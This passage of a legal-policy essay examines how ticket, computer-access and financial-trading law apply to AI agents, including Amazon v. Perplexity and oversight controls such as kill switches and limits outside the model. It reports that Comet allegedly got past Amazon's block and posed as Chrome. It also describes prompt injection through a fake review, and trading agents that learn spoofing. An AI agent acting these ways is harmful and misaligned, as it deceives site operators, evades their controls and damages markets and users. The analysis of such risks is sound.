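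In the EU, Dana's false accounts wouldn't break the ticket ban if she kept the tickets. If she resold eight of them for profit, the ban would apply only if she was acting as a trader, and a single sale probably wouldn't make her one. A professional reseller who hired students to open the accounts by hand could argue that he hadn't used automated means. Under the BOTS Act, it doesn't matter whether people or software open the accounts.

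### Naming a tool or naming a wrong

The BOTS Act needed no amendment when brokers moved from scripts to hired workers, and it needs none for AI agents. The TCPA's autodialer ban, by contrast, lost most of its force once callers stopped using number generators. A legislature that wants a rule to outlast current technology therefore has good reason to copy the BOTS Act's trigger.

One weakness of the trigger is that it lets private companies decide what the law protects. A seller that posts a limit and builds a control gets federal protection for both, even against a mother who uses a second email address to get around the limit. Anyone copying the Act for games consoles would have to decide whether every shop's limit deserves that protection, or only limits that serve a purpose such as fair access.

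The BOTS Act also covers only evasion. Suppose 10,000 fans each have an agent that buys four tickets through the fan's own account as soon as a sale opens. The theater sells out before anyone typing by hand reaches the checkout. The Act does not apply, because nobody has used a false name, bypassed a control or exceeded the purchase limit. The seller could respond by assigning places in the queue at random, and the Act would then prohibit evasion of that rule too.

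## Website access: whose permission an agent needs

The BOTS Act protects limits on buying event tickets, so it doesn't help a shop that wants to keep AI agents off its website. The shop has to rely on a computer-crime statute, its own terms of service, or an old property claim called trespass to chattels. All three depend on whether the visitor had permission. An agent that shops in a customer's account has the customer's permission but often lacks the shop's.

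### The law on unwelcome visitors

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. Congress passed the first version in 1984 to protect government and bank computers, and the Act now covers nearly any computer connected to the internet. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Victims can also sue. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote that they must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, lacked authorization or exceeded it, and obtained information, and that losses totaled at least $5,000 within a year. The Act doesn't define "authorization" or specify who can give it when one person holds the account and another owns the server.

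A website's terms of service are a contract with its users, and they now often ban automated access or credential sharing. A site can close the account of a user who breaks the terms, or sue for its losses, but breaking a contract isn't a crime. The terms bind only people who have agreed to them, usually by opening an account.

Trespass to chattels covers interference with movable property, such as borrowing a neighbor's lawnmower without asking and breaking it. Lawyers began applying it to computer servers in the 1990s. The owner must show some harm to the property, which is hard when the visitor has only loaded a few web pages.

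### The older cases

Bidder's Edge ran a website that let people search many online auctions at once. To build it, the company sent a crawler, or scraping program, to eBay, and continued after eBay told it to stop. The crawler produced about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic, according to Pattison and colleagues. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California treated the visits as a trespass and ordered the company to stop. The load was small, but the judge reasoned that other companies would copy Bidder's Edge and that together they could slow or crash the site. The crawler wasn't acting for any particular eBay customer, so only eBay's permission was at issue.

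Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, the California Supreme Court made this claim harder to win. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent emails criticizing the company to tens of thousands of its staff. The court rejected Intel's trespass claim because the emails hadn't damaged or impaired its computers. One shopper's agent probably wouldn't impair a website's computers either, since it loads roughly the pages the shopper would have loaded, but ten million agents that each check a price every minute might.

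Power Ventures let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. It offered rewards to users who invited others, and with those users' consent its software sent invitations to their friends through Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block Power, which switched to other internet addresses. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power could at first have reasonably taken the users' consent as permission, but that after the letter it needed Facebook's as well. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and carries a shotgun into the bank, which can then ban him even though he has the friend's permission to open the box.

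In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant took money to look up a license plate in a police database. He used his own valid password, though department policy allowed searches only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because the owner had given him access to that part of the database and his reasons for using it didn't matter. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* quotes the Court's worry that punishing every breach of a computer-use policy would attach criminal penalties to "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". The justices left open whether a contract can close off part of a computer, or whether only a technical barrier such as a password can.

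hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles and used them to tell employers which of their staff might be about to quit. LinkedIn sent a cease-and-desist letter, as Facebook had, but in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) the Ninth Circuit thought the CFAA probably didn't apply. Anyone could read the profiles without a password, so nobody needed permission. hiQ then lost on LinkedIn's terms of service, which banned automated collection and which hiQ had accepted.

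By 2022, a company faced little risk under the CFAA for sending software to public pages. It ran a serious risk if it logged in to users' accounts against the site owner's wishes, and personal shopping agents need to log in.

### What Comet did on Amazon

In 2025 the AI startup Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent, the Assistant. If a shopper asks for a cheap black umbrella, the Assistant takes a screenshot of the Amazon page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. The browser on the shopper's computer then loads the next page. The shopper is usually logged in, so the Assistant can use her account to place an order.

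Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products couldn't use the store. The following account comes mostly from Amazon's complaint. On 19 August 2025 Amazon set up a technical barrier against Comet, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In October Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop, and in November it sued.

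Amazon's complaint focuses on identification. A browser normally sends each website a short line of text, the user-agent string, that names the software. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, and Amazon alleges that Comet's agent identified itself as Google Chrome. In a passage quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon says the agent therefore "covertly poses as a human customer". Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the agent.

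In its cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) also objected that Comet didn't let customers add a product to a delivery they had already scheduled, and that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security.

Perplexity answered that the Assistant acts for the shopper and has whatever rights the shopper has. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it also said that Comet stores login details only on the user's device, and that Amazon cared more about showing people ads and sponsored results than about making shopping easier. In a company post quoted by CX Dive, Perplexity accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor".

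### The March order

Judge Maxine Chesney, in the federal trial court in San Francisco, called the case a close one at the hearing and then ruled for Amazon on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) describes the central question as whether the customer's consent authorized the agent or the site's terms controlled. Chesney concluded that a customer's consent isn't enough once the site has refused.

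The order was a preliminary injunction, which a court grants early in a case to prevent harm before trial. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity asked for a $1 billion bond from Amazon to cover Perplexity's losses if the order proved wrong, but Chesney refused, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect.

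### The August reversal

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction, becoming the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges barely discussed authorization because they first considered whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all, and thought it probably hadn't.

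Smith reasoned that the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so someone else had to be doing the accessing. Under *Van Buren*, access means entering a computer system or part of one. The panel adopted a description from *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and others. In that description, only the browser communicates with Amazon's servers, while Perplexity's servers exchange screenshots and instructions with the shopper's computer. The panel concluded that the shopper accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

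The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal laws narrowly. If Perplexity were illegally accessing Amazon's computers, a shopper who turned on the Assistant might be guilty of aiding it, and Smith doubted that Congress would have wanted that. The California computer-access claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

Smith called Amazon's evidence of harm weak. The company's witnesses said the Assistant might not find the best price or delivery method, a harm that falls mostly on the shopper. Only one of the cyber risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

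Kieran McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, called Chesney's short trial court order "a shockingly poor effort", and the panel's account of the technology is fuller. But the decision can't rest only on whose computer connects to Amazon. A criminal who hijacks a thousand home computers and directs them to break into a bank never connects to the bank directly, and no court would let him off for that reason. Comet's case is different because its users asked for the help. The panel seems to have seen the problem, because it left open whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant in a way that amounts to entering Amazon's servers.

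The ruling therefore leaves the two-permission reasoning of *Power Ventures* standing. Smith remarked that the judges in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused on authorization. A company whose own computers log in to a site could still need both the user's permission and the site's. Some agents work this way, including ChatGPT Agent, which launched with a browser that runs on OpenAI's machines. Lawyers can now reasonably ask whether the legality of a purchase depends on where the agent's browser runs, though it would be odd if it did.

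### After the ruling

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues in the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that evidence about its own servers contradicted (Ana Maria Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The panel limited its decision to the record in front of it, so new evidence about the servers could matter a good deal. There appears to have been no further ruling by early December.

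Constantin notes that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law. The panel had suggested this route in a footnote, which said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. But contract law is awkward to use here because the customer is the one who agreed to the terms, and Amazon has little wish to sue its customers. To use the terms against Perplexity, Amazon would need to show that Perplexity had itself accepted them or had wrongfully induced customers to break them. The panel expressly left tort claims for such inducement undecided.

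A site can also block an agent without suing. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse on the weekend before it filed the amended complaint, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see people's passwords. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. The August ruling doesn't prevent such blocks, but it affects what happens if an agent's maker gets around one.

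Airlines have had the same dispute with travel agents. Ryanair sued Booking.com in Delaware over outside firms that logged in to Ryanair's website to buy seats for Booking.com's customers. In July 2024 a jury found a CFAA violation, but in January 2025 the judge set the verdict aside because Ryanair hadn't proved the required $5,000 in losses. Amazon would have less trouble meeting that requirement, since Chesney found that Amazon's staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

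### Should an agent need both permissions?

Security is the strongest argument for letting a site veto agents. An agent in a logged-in account can spend money and read past orders. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and the model follows them as if they came from the user. A fake product review might include an instruction to change the delivery address. The shop would then have an angry customer and a disputed payment, though it did not choose the agent and had no chance to test it. The shop also pays for the extra traffic and for distinguishing legitimate agents from fraudsters who imitate them.

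Amazon also makes a broader argument about control. Its spokesperson, quoted by Constantin, compared agents to food-delivery apps and said such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits only partly, because a delivery app sells the restaurant's food under its own brand to its own customers. Comet's user pays Amazon and has an Amazon account in her own name, so she is more like someone who sends a friend to pick up her dinner.

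Pattison and colleagues base their case on that sort of delegation. They argue that a helper authorized to exercise someone's right needs no new right of its own. If a customer may look up her orders and buy a kettle, her agent may do both for her, and there should be a strong presumption against blocking the agent.

The other main objection is that a veto backed by criminal law would let Amazon keep out a rival's agent while admitting its own. Amazon launched shopping agents in 2025, and it sells advertising space that an agent may ignore. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief, filed with the American Civil Liberties Union, which warned that Amazon's reading of the law would chill journalism and research in the public interest. Reporters and academics also collect information with tools that websites would rather exclude.

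The court in *Power Ventures* compared Facebook to a bank that bans a visitor carrying a shotgun. The bank had a good reason, but under the decision a site's refusal counts whatever the reason, and that seems to be its main weakness as a rule for agents. Pattison and colleagues would allow only restrictions that address a concrete harm by the least restrictive means available. An online shop could then make an agent hand the last step of a purchase back to the customer, or limit how many pages it loads per minute, but couldn't ban it for skipping the ads.

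The proposal asks a lot of small websites, which can't afford to argue in court about whether a block was proportionate. But it would give agents more reason to identify themselves. If sites can block any agent for any reason, honest agents are the easiest to block, so every maker has a reason to disguise its agent. Sites can expect agents to identify themselves only if doing so doesn't automatically get them blocked.

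### Permission, equipment and voice

The CFAA prohibits unauthorized access whether a person or a program does it. Associates of David Nosal, a former executive at a recruitment firm, searched the firm's database by hand, using a password lent by an employee. The Ninth Circuit upheld Nosal's conviction in 2016 because the firm had withdrawn its permission, and the employee's consent couldn't replace it. A fully automated agent could have lawfully searched the database with the firm's permission.

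The TCPA, by contrast, applies to a call because it uses an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice, and only then makes an exception for consent. Permission is also simpler on the phone, because the person who answers can usually give all the consent the law requires. On a website, the customer and the site's owner each have a claim to decide whether an agent may have access.

The CFAA doesn't specify a particular kind of machine, so it hasn't gone out of date as the autodialer definition did. But it lets a private company's wishes help decide what is a crime. The BOTS Act also enforces private companies' rules, but only posted purchase limits and order rules for events of a certain size. Under the CFAA, a website owner can refuse permission for any reason and in a private letter. This is a good reason for courts to read the CFAA narrowly, as the Ninth Circuit did.

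### Dana's agent buys a kettle

Suppose Dana sends her agent to an online shop whose terms ban AI agents. If the agent only compares kettles on public pages without logging in, *hiQ* suggests that it needs nobody's permission under the CFAA. The terms probably don't bind Dana either if she has never agreed to them. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge allowed a company to collect public data from Facebook and Instagram while logged out.

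Dana then logs in, and the agent buys the kettle through a browser on her laptop. In the western states, where the August ruling binds trial courts, Dana counts as accessing the shop's website, and the agent's maker probably doesn't. She has still broken the shop's terms, so the shop could cancel the order or close her account.

If the browser runs on the operator's servers instead, and the shop has told the operator to stay away, the facts look much more like *Power Ventures*. The operator could argue that Dana is still accessing the shop and the server is only a tool, but no appeals court has accepted this argument yet.

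Suppose the shop closes Dana's account and she tells the agent to keep using the shop through her sister's. Delegation doesn't help her much, because she has lost her own permission to use the shop and has none to pass on.

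## Algorithmic trading: duties on the firm that runs the system

An agent that has permission to act may still be unreliable. Dana's agent could have her consent and the shop's and still order 400 kettles because of a software fault. The laws on calls, tickets and website access don't require anyone to test an agent beforehand or to be able to stop it. Financial regulators require both of firms that trade by computer. They permit automated trading, which most professional traders now use, and put duties on the firm that runs the system.

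### What counts as algorithmic trading

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/65/EU* (2014), known as MiFID II, is the EU's main law on financial markets. Article 4(1)(39) defines algorithmic trading as trading in which "a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with "limited or no human intervention".

The parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards, such as by changing or cancelling it. Trading is algorithmic if a computer decides even one of these, as when a fund manager sets the price and quantity and a program picks only the timing.

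The definition excludes systems that only route orders to trading venues, confirm them, or process trades afterwards. A router that only chooses which exchange receives a finished order is therefore excluded, but one that also splits the order into pieces is covered because it decides quantities.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017), a system operates with "limited or no human intervention" if it makes decisions "according to pre-determined parameters" at any one stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order.

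ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, took this further in a February briefing to national supervisors. It considers trading algorithmic even at firms that make a trader authorize each order before it goes out, because a computer still sets the price or quantity. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is outside the definition, as long as no algorithm carries out the trade.

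US courts reached nearly the opposite result on telephones, where a worker's click could keep a dialing system from being an autodialer. ESMA's approach makes evasion harder, since a firm can't escape its duties by hiring someone to click "approve" on every order. But it gives little effect to the words "limited or no human intervention". A trader who studies each proposed order for ten minutes and rejects half of them is intervening a good deal. The briefing isn't binding, so a firm could still make that argument in court.

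A firm that tells a language-model agent to "look after this portfolio" might argue that nobody had "pre-determined" anything, because the agent works out its own steps. The argument would probably fail, because it would exempt the least predictable systems from the rules and because ESMA's list of covered activities already includes strategies driven by machine learning. A legislature copying the definition would still do well to leave out "pre-determined".

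### What an EU firm has to do

A firm needs a license before it can trade professionally in the EU. If it uses algorithms, Article 17 of MiFID II also requires its systems to be resilient, stay within trading limits, and not send erroneous orders. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, sets out the details.

Before a firm launches or substantially updates an algorithm, it must test the algorithm away from live trading and check that it communicates properly with the exchange's systems. The algorithm must keep working when the market is under stress. Someone chosen by senior management must authorize the launch, and the firm must set limits in advance on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the size of its orders and the number of venues it uses. For every material software change, the firm records what changed, when, who made the change and who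 approved it.

Once the algorithm is running, its orders pass through automatic checks before they reach an exchange. A price collar blocks any order priced outside set bounds. Other checks cap the value and size of an order, and the number of messages the firm sends. A throttle counts how often a strategy has run and, after a set number of repetitions, disables the system until a designated staff member switches it back on.

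ESMA treats hard blocks, which a trader can't override, as mandatory and recommends soft blocks, which are warnings. It also expects firms to add up the small orders that an algorithm cuts from a larger one, because a program stuck in a loop can send thousands of orders that each look acceptable.

While the firm is trading, both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk team must watch it in real time. Alerts have to appear within five seconds of the event. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the people on duty at all times.

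The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue. ESMA (2017) called this essential, particularly when an algorithm isn't behaving as expected. The functionality only works if the firm knows which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, and it can't reverse a trade that has already happened.

Every year the firm reviews its algorithms, its controls and its compliance with Article 17, and its risk staff write a report for senior management to approve. The firm must also show that its systems can withstand twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume they handled in the previous six months.

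Finally, the firm must notify its own national regulator that it trades by algorithm, as well as the regulator of any exchange where it does so as a member. It doesn't need approval for each algorithm, but its own regulator can ask at any time for a description of its strategies, limits and tests.

Under RTS 6, a firm stays fully responsible for these duties when it buys or outsources the technology, and it must know enough about the product to comply. Some firms give clients direct electronic access, which lets them send orders to an exchange under the firm's trading code. Such a firm must check those orders against limits that only it can change, even if the clients have their own controls.

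### Recording which algorithm did what

RTS 6 distinguishes investment decision algorithms, which decide what to buy or sell, from execution algorithms, which carry out the decision. An investment decision algorithm might choose the wrong company's shares, while an execution algorithm might buy the right shares so fast that it pushes up the price.

Firms also distinguish people from algorithms in the reports they send regulators about their trades. A British version of the EU rule appears in *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, part of the handbook of the UK's financial regulator, the FCA. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and field 59 does the same for execution. If a fund manager chooses the shares and a program sells them, field 57 identifies the manager and field 59 the program.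 A firm fills in field 57 only when it trades for itself or has discretion over a client's money, because otherwise the client made the decision.

These fields don't explain why an algorithm acted as it did. They let an investigator start with the right system and the right people.

### The US rule on access to markets

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took a different approach in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. Its Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange or that let customers do so, whether a person or a program chose the order. The rule ended "naked access", in which some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks.

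The broker must have controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. It must also block orders that would break rules that apply before an order is placed, let only approved people use the system, and show its surveillance staff each trade immediately. With narrow exceptions, the broker itself must control these checks. It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

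The SEC therefore didn't need to define an algorithm. The rule applies at the point that every order has to pass through, and whoever controls that point has to check the orders.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, showed what happens when those checks are missing. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange opened a new program for small investors' orders, and Knight had written code to take part. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers that ran Knight's order router, and nobody reviewed the work.

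The new code reused a software switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. Power Peg split a large order into small ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count, and hadn't checked that Power Peg still worked.

When the market opened at 9:30, orders that reached the eighth server switched on Power Peg, which kept trading without counting the shares it had already traded. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against Knight, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, covering 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.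 Investors rescued the firm within days, and it merged with a rival, Getco, the next year.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Then, while trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and the old function started running on those servers too.

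A hard limit on Knight's total position would have stopped the losses soonest. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing happened automatically when Knight exceeded it. At that morning's average pace, the firm was taking on about $2 million of new positions every second. A check comparing the small orders leaving the router with the large ones entering it would also have worked, as would a throttle like the one in RTS 6. A second person checking the servers might have prevented the episode. The ability to cancel orders would have helped less on its own, because it doesn't affect completed trades and the faulty program would have kept sending new orders.

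Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the market access rule. The rule had applied to the firm for about a year by the time of the accident, so the accident is evidence both that the controls are needed and that a legal duty doesn't ensure firms adopt them.

A later case shows why the difference between hard and soft blocks matters. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. A hard block stopped $255 billion of it, but the trader overrode a soft block, a pop-up warning. His approval let an algorithm sell $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before he cancelled the rest. UK regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in 2024. After the May 2022 crash, ESMA reviewed firms' pre-trade controls across the EU and found that most firms had them but that some were not robust.

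### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

In November 2015, the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), proposed Regulation AT, which was closer to the EU's rules. It would have required automated traders to test their systems, set limits and monitor their trading. Some trading firms that had never had to register with the CFTC would have had to do so.

The most disputed part would have required firms to keep their source code in a repository and show it to the CFTC or the Justice Department on request, without a subpoena (a formal legal demand that the recipient can challenge in court). The CFTC wanted to be able to find out why an algorithm had disrupted a market. Trading firms replied that their code was their most valuable secret and that a government copy could leak. Christopher Giancarlo, a Republican commissioner, objected to the government getting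 such property without a subpoena.

The CFTC narrowed its proposal in November 2016. The revised version required either a subpoena or a special request approved by a vote of the commissioners, and it covered only firms above a certain trading volume. Giancarlo became chairman in 2017, and the CFTC formally withdrew the whole proposal in June 2020.

In December 2020 the CFTC instead adopted three short principles for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, put every electronic order through its own pre-trade controls, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Commissioner Dan Berkovitz, who dissented, thought the principles too vague and too deferential to the exchanges. But they have the advantage that an exchange already sees every order in its market and can block a bad one without knowing anything about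 the code that produced it.

The dispute over source code would probably go differently for AI agents. An investigator could find the line that failed in a trading firm's code. An AI agent's code would reveal much less, because a language model's behavior comes mostly from billions of numerical weights that nobody can read in that way. A regulator would learn more from logs of the agent's instructions, the information it received and the steps it took. Those logs would contain less of the developer's confidential information but much more of the user's.

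### Finding a person's intent in a program

Some trading offenses depend on the trader's intent. "Spoofing", which Congress banned in 2010, is placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it. A trader who wants to buy at a lower price can place large sell orders to push the price down, buy, and then cancel the sell orders. Traders also routinely cancel orders for honest reasons, so intent separates the crime from normal business.

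In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit had to find that intent behind orders that a computer had sent. In 2011, the futures trader Michael Coscia used two programs that placed a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other. The large orders moved the price towards the small one. Once the small order was filled, the programs cancelled the large ones and repeated the process in the opposite direction. They also cancelled a large order after a fraction of a second, or as soon as anyone accepted part of it. Coscia made about $1.4 million in less than three months.

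A jury convicted Coscia in 2015, in the first criminal trial under the spoofing ban, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. The programmer who built his trading programs testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as a decoy and to disappear if they were at risk of being accepted. The trading data fit this testimony. On one exchange, about 36% of Coscia's small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Fewer than 1% of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

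Coscia argued that many legitimate orders come with instructions to cancel. The court answered that traders place those orders hoping to trade if certain conditions arise, whereas Coscia had designed his large orders to avoid trading. Because he had fixed the design in advance, the court did not need to ask what he was thinking when each order went out.

The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent when its user or operator gives it a dishonest plan. Suppose Dana tells her agent to reserve tables at six restaurants for Saturday and cancel five of them that day. No spoofing law covers restaurants, but her instruction would be good evidence that she never intended to keep five of the bookings.

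This reasoning works badly if the agent learns to spoof by itself. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) warns that trading agents can learn manipulative strategies, and includes a case study in which spoofing emerges among several agents. If an operator asked only for profit and didn't know how the agent made it, a US prosecutor would struggle to show that anybody intended to cancel the orders. EU law handles this better, because its ban on market manipulation also covers orders that give misleading signals, whatever the trader intended. RTS 6 also requires firms to run automated surveillance for signs of manipulation, and an operator who ignored repeated alerts would find it hard to claim they didn't know.

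### What regulators have said about AI

Most regulators have so far applied existing rules to AI. ESMA's 2026 briefing explains how MiFID II and RTS 6 apply to AI, while acknowledging that neither mentions it. Compliance staff must understand in general terms how the firm's algorithms work, so the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. When setting limits, firms should consider whether the signals behind their trades come from "deterministic or non-deterministic technologies", meaning whether the same input always gives the same result. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to an untested material change, and suggests that firms consider testing again after retraining a model. The EU's AI Act does not currently list AI trading systems as a high-risk use, though the Commission reviews the list every year.

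In the United States, the SEC withdrew a proposal in June 2025 that would have regulated conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology on investors. In a report that December, FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, mentioned the risks that an AI agent might act without human approval, go beyond what its user intended, or take so many steps that nobody could trace how it reached a result.

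The Bank of England has been more worried about the market as a whole. In April 2025 its Financial Policy Committee warned that widespread use of similar AI models could lead firms to take similar positions and then sell at the same time in a crisis. It also said a model could learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to cause them.

### Trading agents built on language models

Individual investors can now have an AI agent trade for them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the US broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. It also reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee in June sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about AI agents on registered brokerages, including whether the agents might act as a herd.

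Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for trading agents. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Seven projects had released code, and none of that code enforced a loss limit or position limit outside the model. Such an agent might be told not to lose more than 5%, but a malfunctioning model might not follow that instruction.

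These are academic projects, and the seven code releases couldn't place real orders, so it isn't very surprising that they lacked a trading firm's controls. A broker that connected one to a US exchange would still have to apply the market access rule. But the most popular design has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, and people may copy it without knowing which controls a firm would have added.

The researchers also gave three language models a shareholding and a fake news headline, and all three sold everything. They did the same when shown the fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes in 2000. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions as these models. One fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents. In a separate simulation with no attacker, 400 agents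 that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

US exchanges pause trading in a stock when its price moves too far too fast. None of the 300 headline runs triggered that pause. Combining automatic halts that didn't wait for the model with firm loss limits outside it removed both effects.

The simulated agents all sold their whole holding in one order and within one decision cycle, which makes a crash more likely than it would be among real investors with different models, instructions and schedules. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and the ordering of the controls is more useful. Each agent placed one ordinary order, which a price or size check might well have let through. RTS 6 and the market access rule mostly target a firm or customer that has gone wrong, while the damage in the simulation comes from hundreds of agents behaving alike.

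Kurshan and colleagues propose that regulators run software agents to watch anonymized data from many firms for such patterns. They also argue that the one-off validation banks use for their risk models doesn't suit systems that keep changing. RTS 6 already requires more than one-off validation, with live monitoring, yearly reviews and tests after each substantial update. Their argument applies more strongly to an operator that rents a model from a developer, because the developer might change the model without the operator noticing.

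### Which duties suit other agents

Several of the trading duties would work for an agent that shops or makes calls. The table gives a plausible version of each.

| Trading duty | Shopping agent | Calling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Test before launch | Trial purchases on copies of shop pages | Trial calls to staff who act as the public |
| Limits outside the model | A cap on spending per purchase and per day | A cap on calls per hour and on repeat calls to one number |
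| Throttle on repetition | Stops after several attempts at the same order | Stops after several unanswered calls |
| Cancel function | Withdraws orders the agent has not yet placed | Ends live calls and clears the queue |
| Records | Who chose the product, and which software ordered it | Who chose the number, and where it came from |

Limits outside the model are the strongest candidate. They're cheap, they work even if no one understands why the agent failed, and both Knight and the simulated crashes suggest that they prevent the worst results. If Dana's agent has a spending cap of $100 a day, a software loop can't make it buy 400 kettles. A user's approval is a weaker safeguard because people click through warnings, as the Citigroup trader did. A purchase approval should at least require the user to confirm the quantity and the total.

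Records would also help prove where a number came from, which is hard to do under the autodialer rules. An operator with a duty like the one in RTS 6 would have to know which instruction and which customer were behind each call, though the person called would still need a way to get that information.

Testing transfers less well to AI agents. Exchanges have published rules and fixed message formats, and a trading firm can practice in a test environment that an exchange or a vendor provides. A shopping agent has to deal with thousands of websites that change without notice. Its operator could test it against common faults, such as a page that fails after payment and could lead the agent to pay again, but not against every shop.

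Price checks have a similar weakness. A computer can easily tell when a share order is far from the current market price, but a secondhand piano has no official price. An agent could compare listings and flag an outlier, but it would sometimes be wrong.

Monitoring AI agents the way RTS 6 requires would be expensive and intrusive. A trading firm watches its own business, but an operator with a million users would have to watch their private shopping and phone calls and keep staff ready to respond to alerts within seconds. Automatic alerts for unusual patterns, such as one agent placing the same order ten times, would catch many faults without anyone reading the conversations.

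The remaining duties depend heavily on institutions that don't exist for shopping. A yearly self-assessment means more when a supervisor can demand to see it and, in serious cases, withdraw the firm's license. Duties to notify a regulator are useful only where one exists. No agency licenses the makers of shopping agents. The FCC comes somewhat closer for calls, since phone companies must file their plans for dealing with robocalls, but that duty falls on the phone companies and not on whoever runs the agent.

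Agents' purchases also do not all pass through one place. An exchange can stop all trading in a share for five minutes. If 10,000 agents react to a false rumor by buying up infant formula, each shop can limit its own sales, but nobody can pause the market. A legislature could instead place the duties on the few companies whose models power most of the agents, though these companies may not see what each agent buys.

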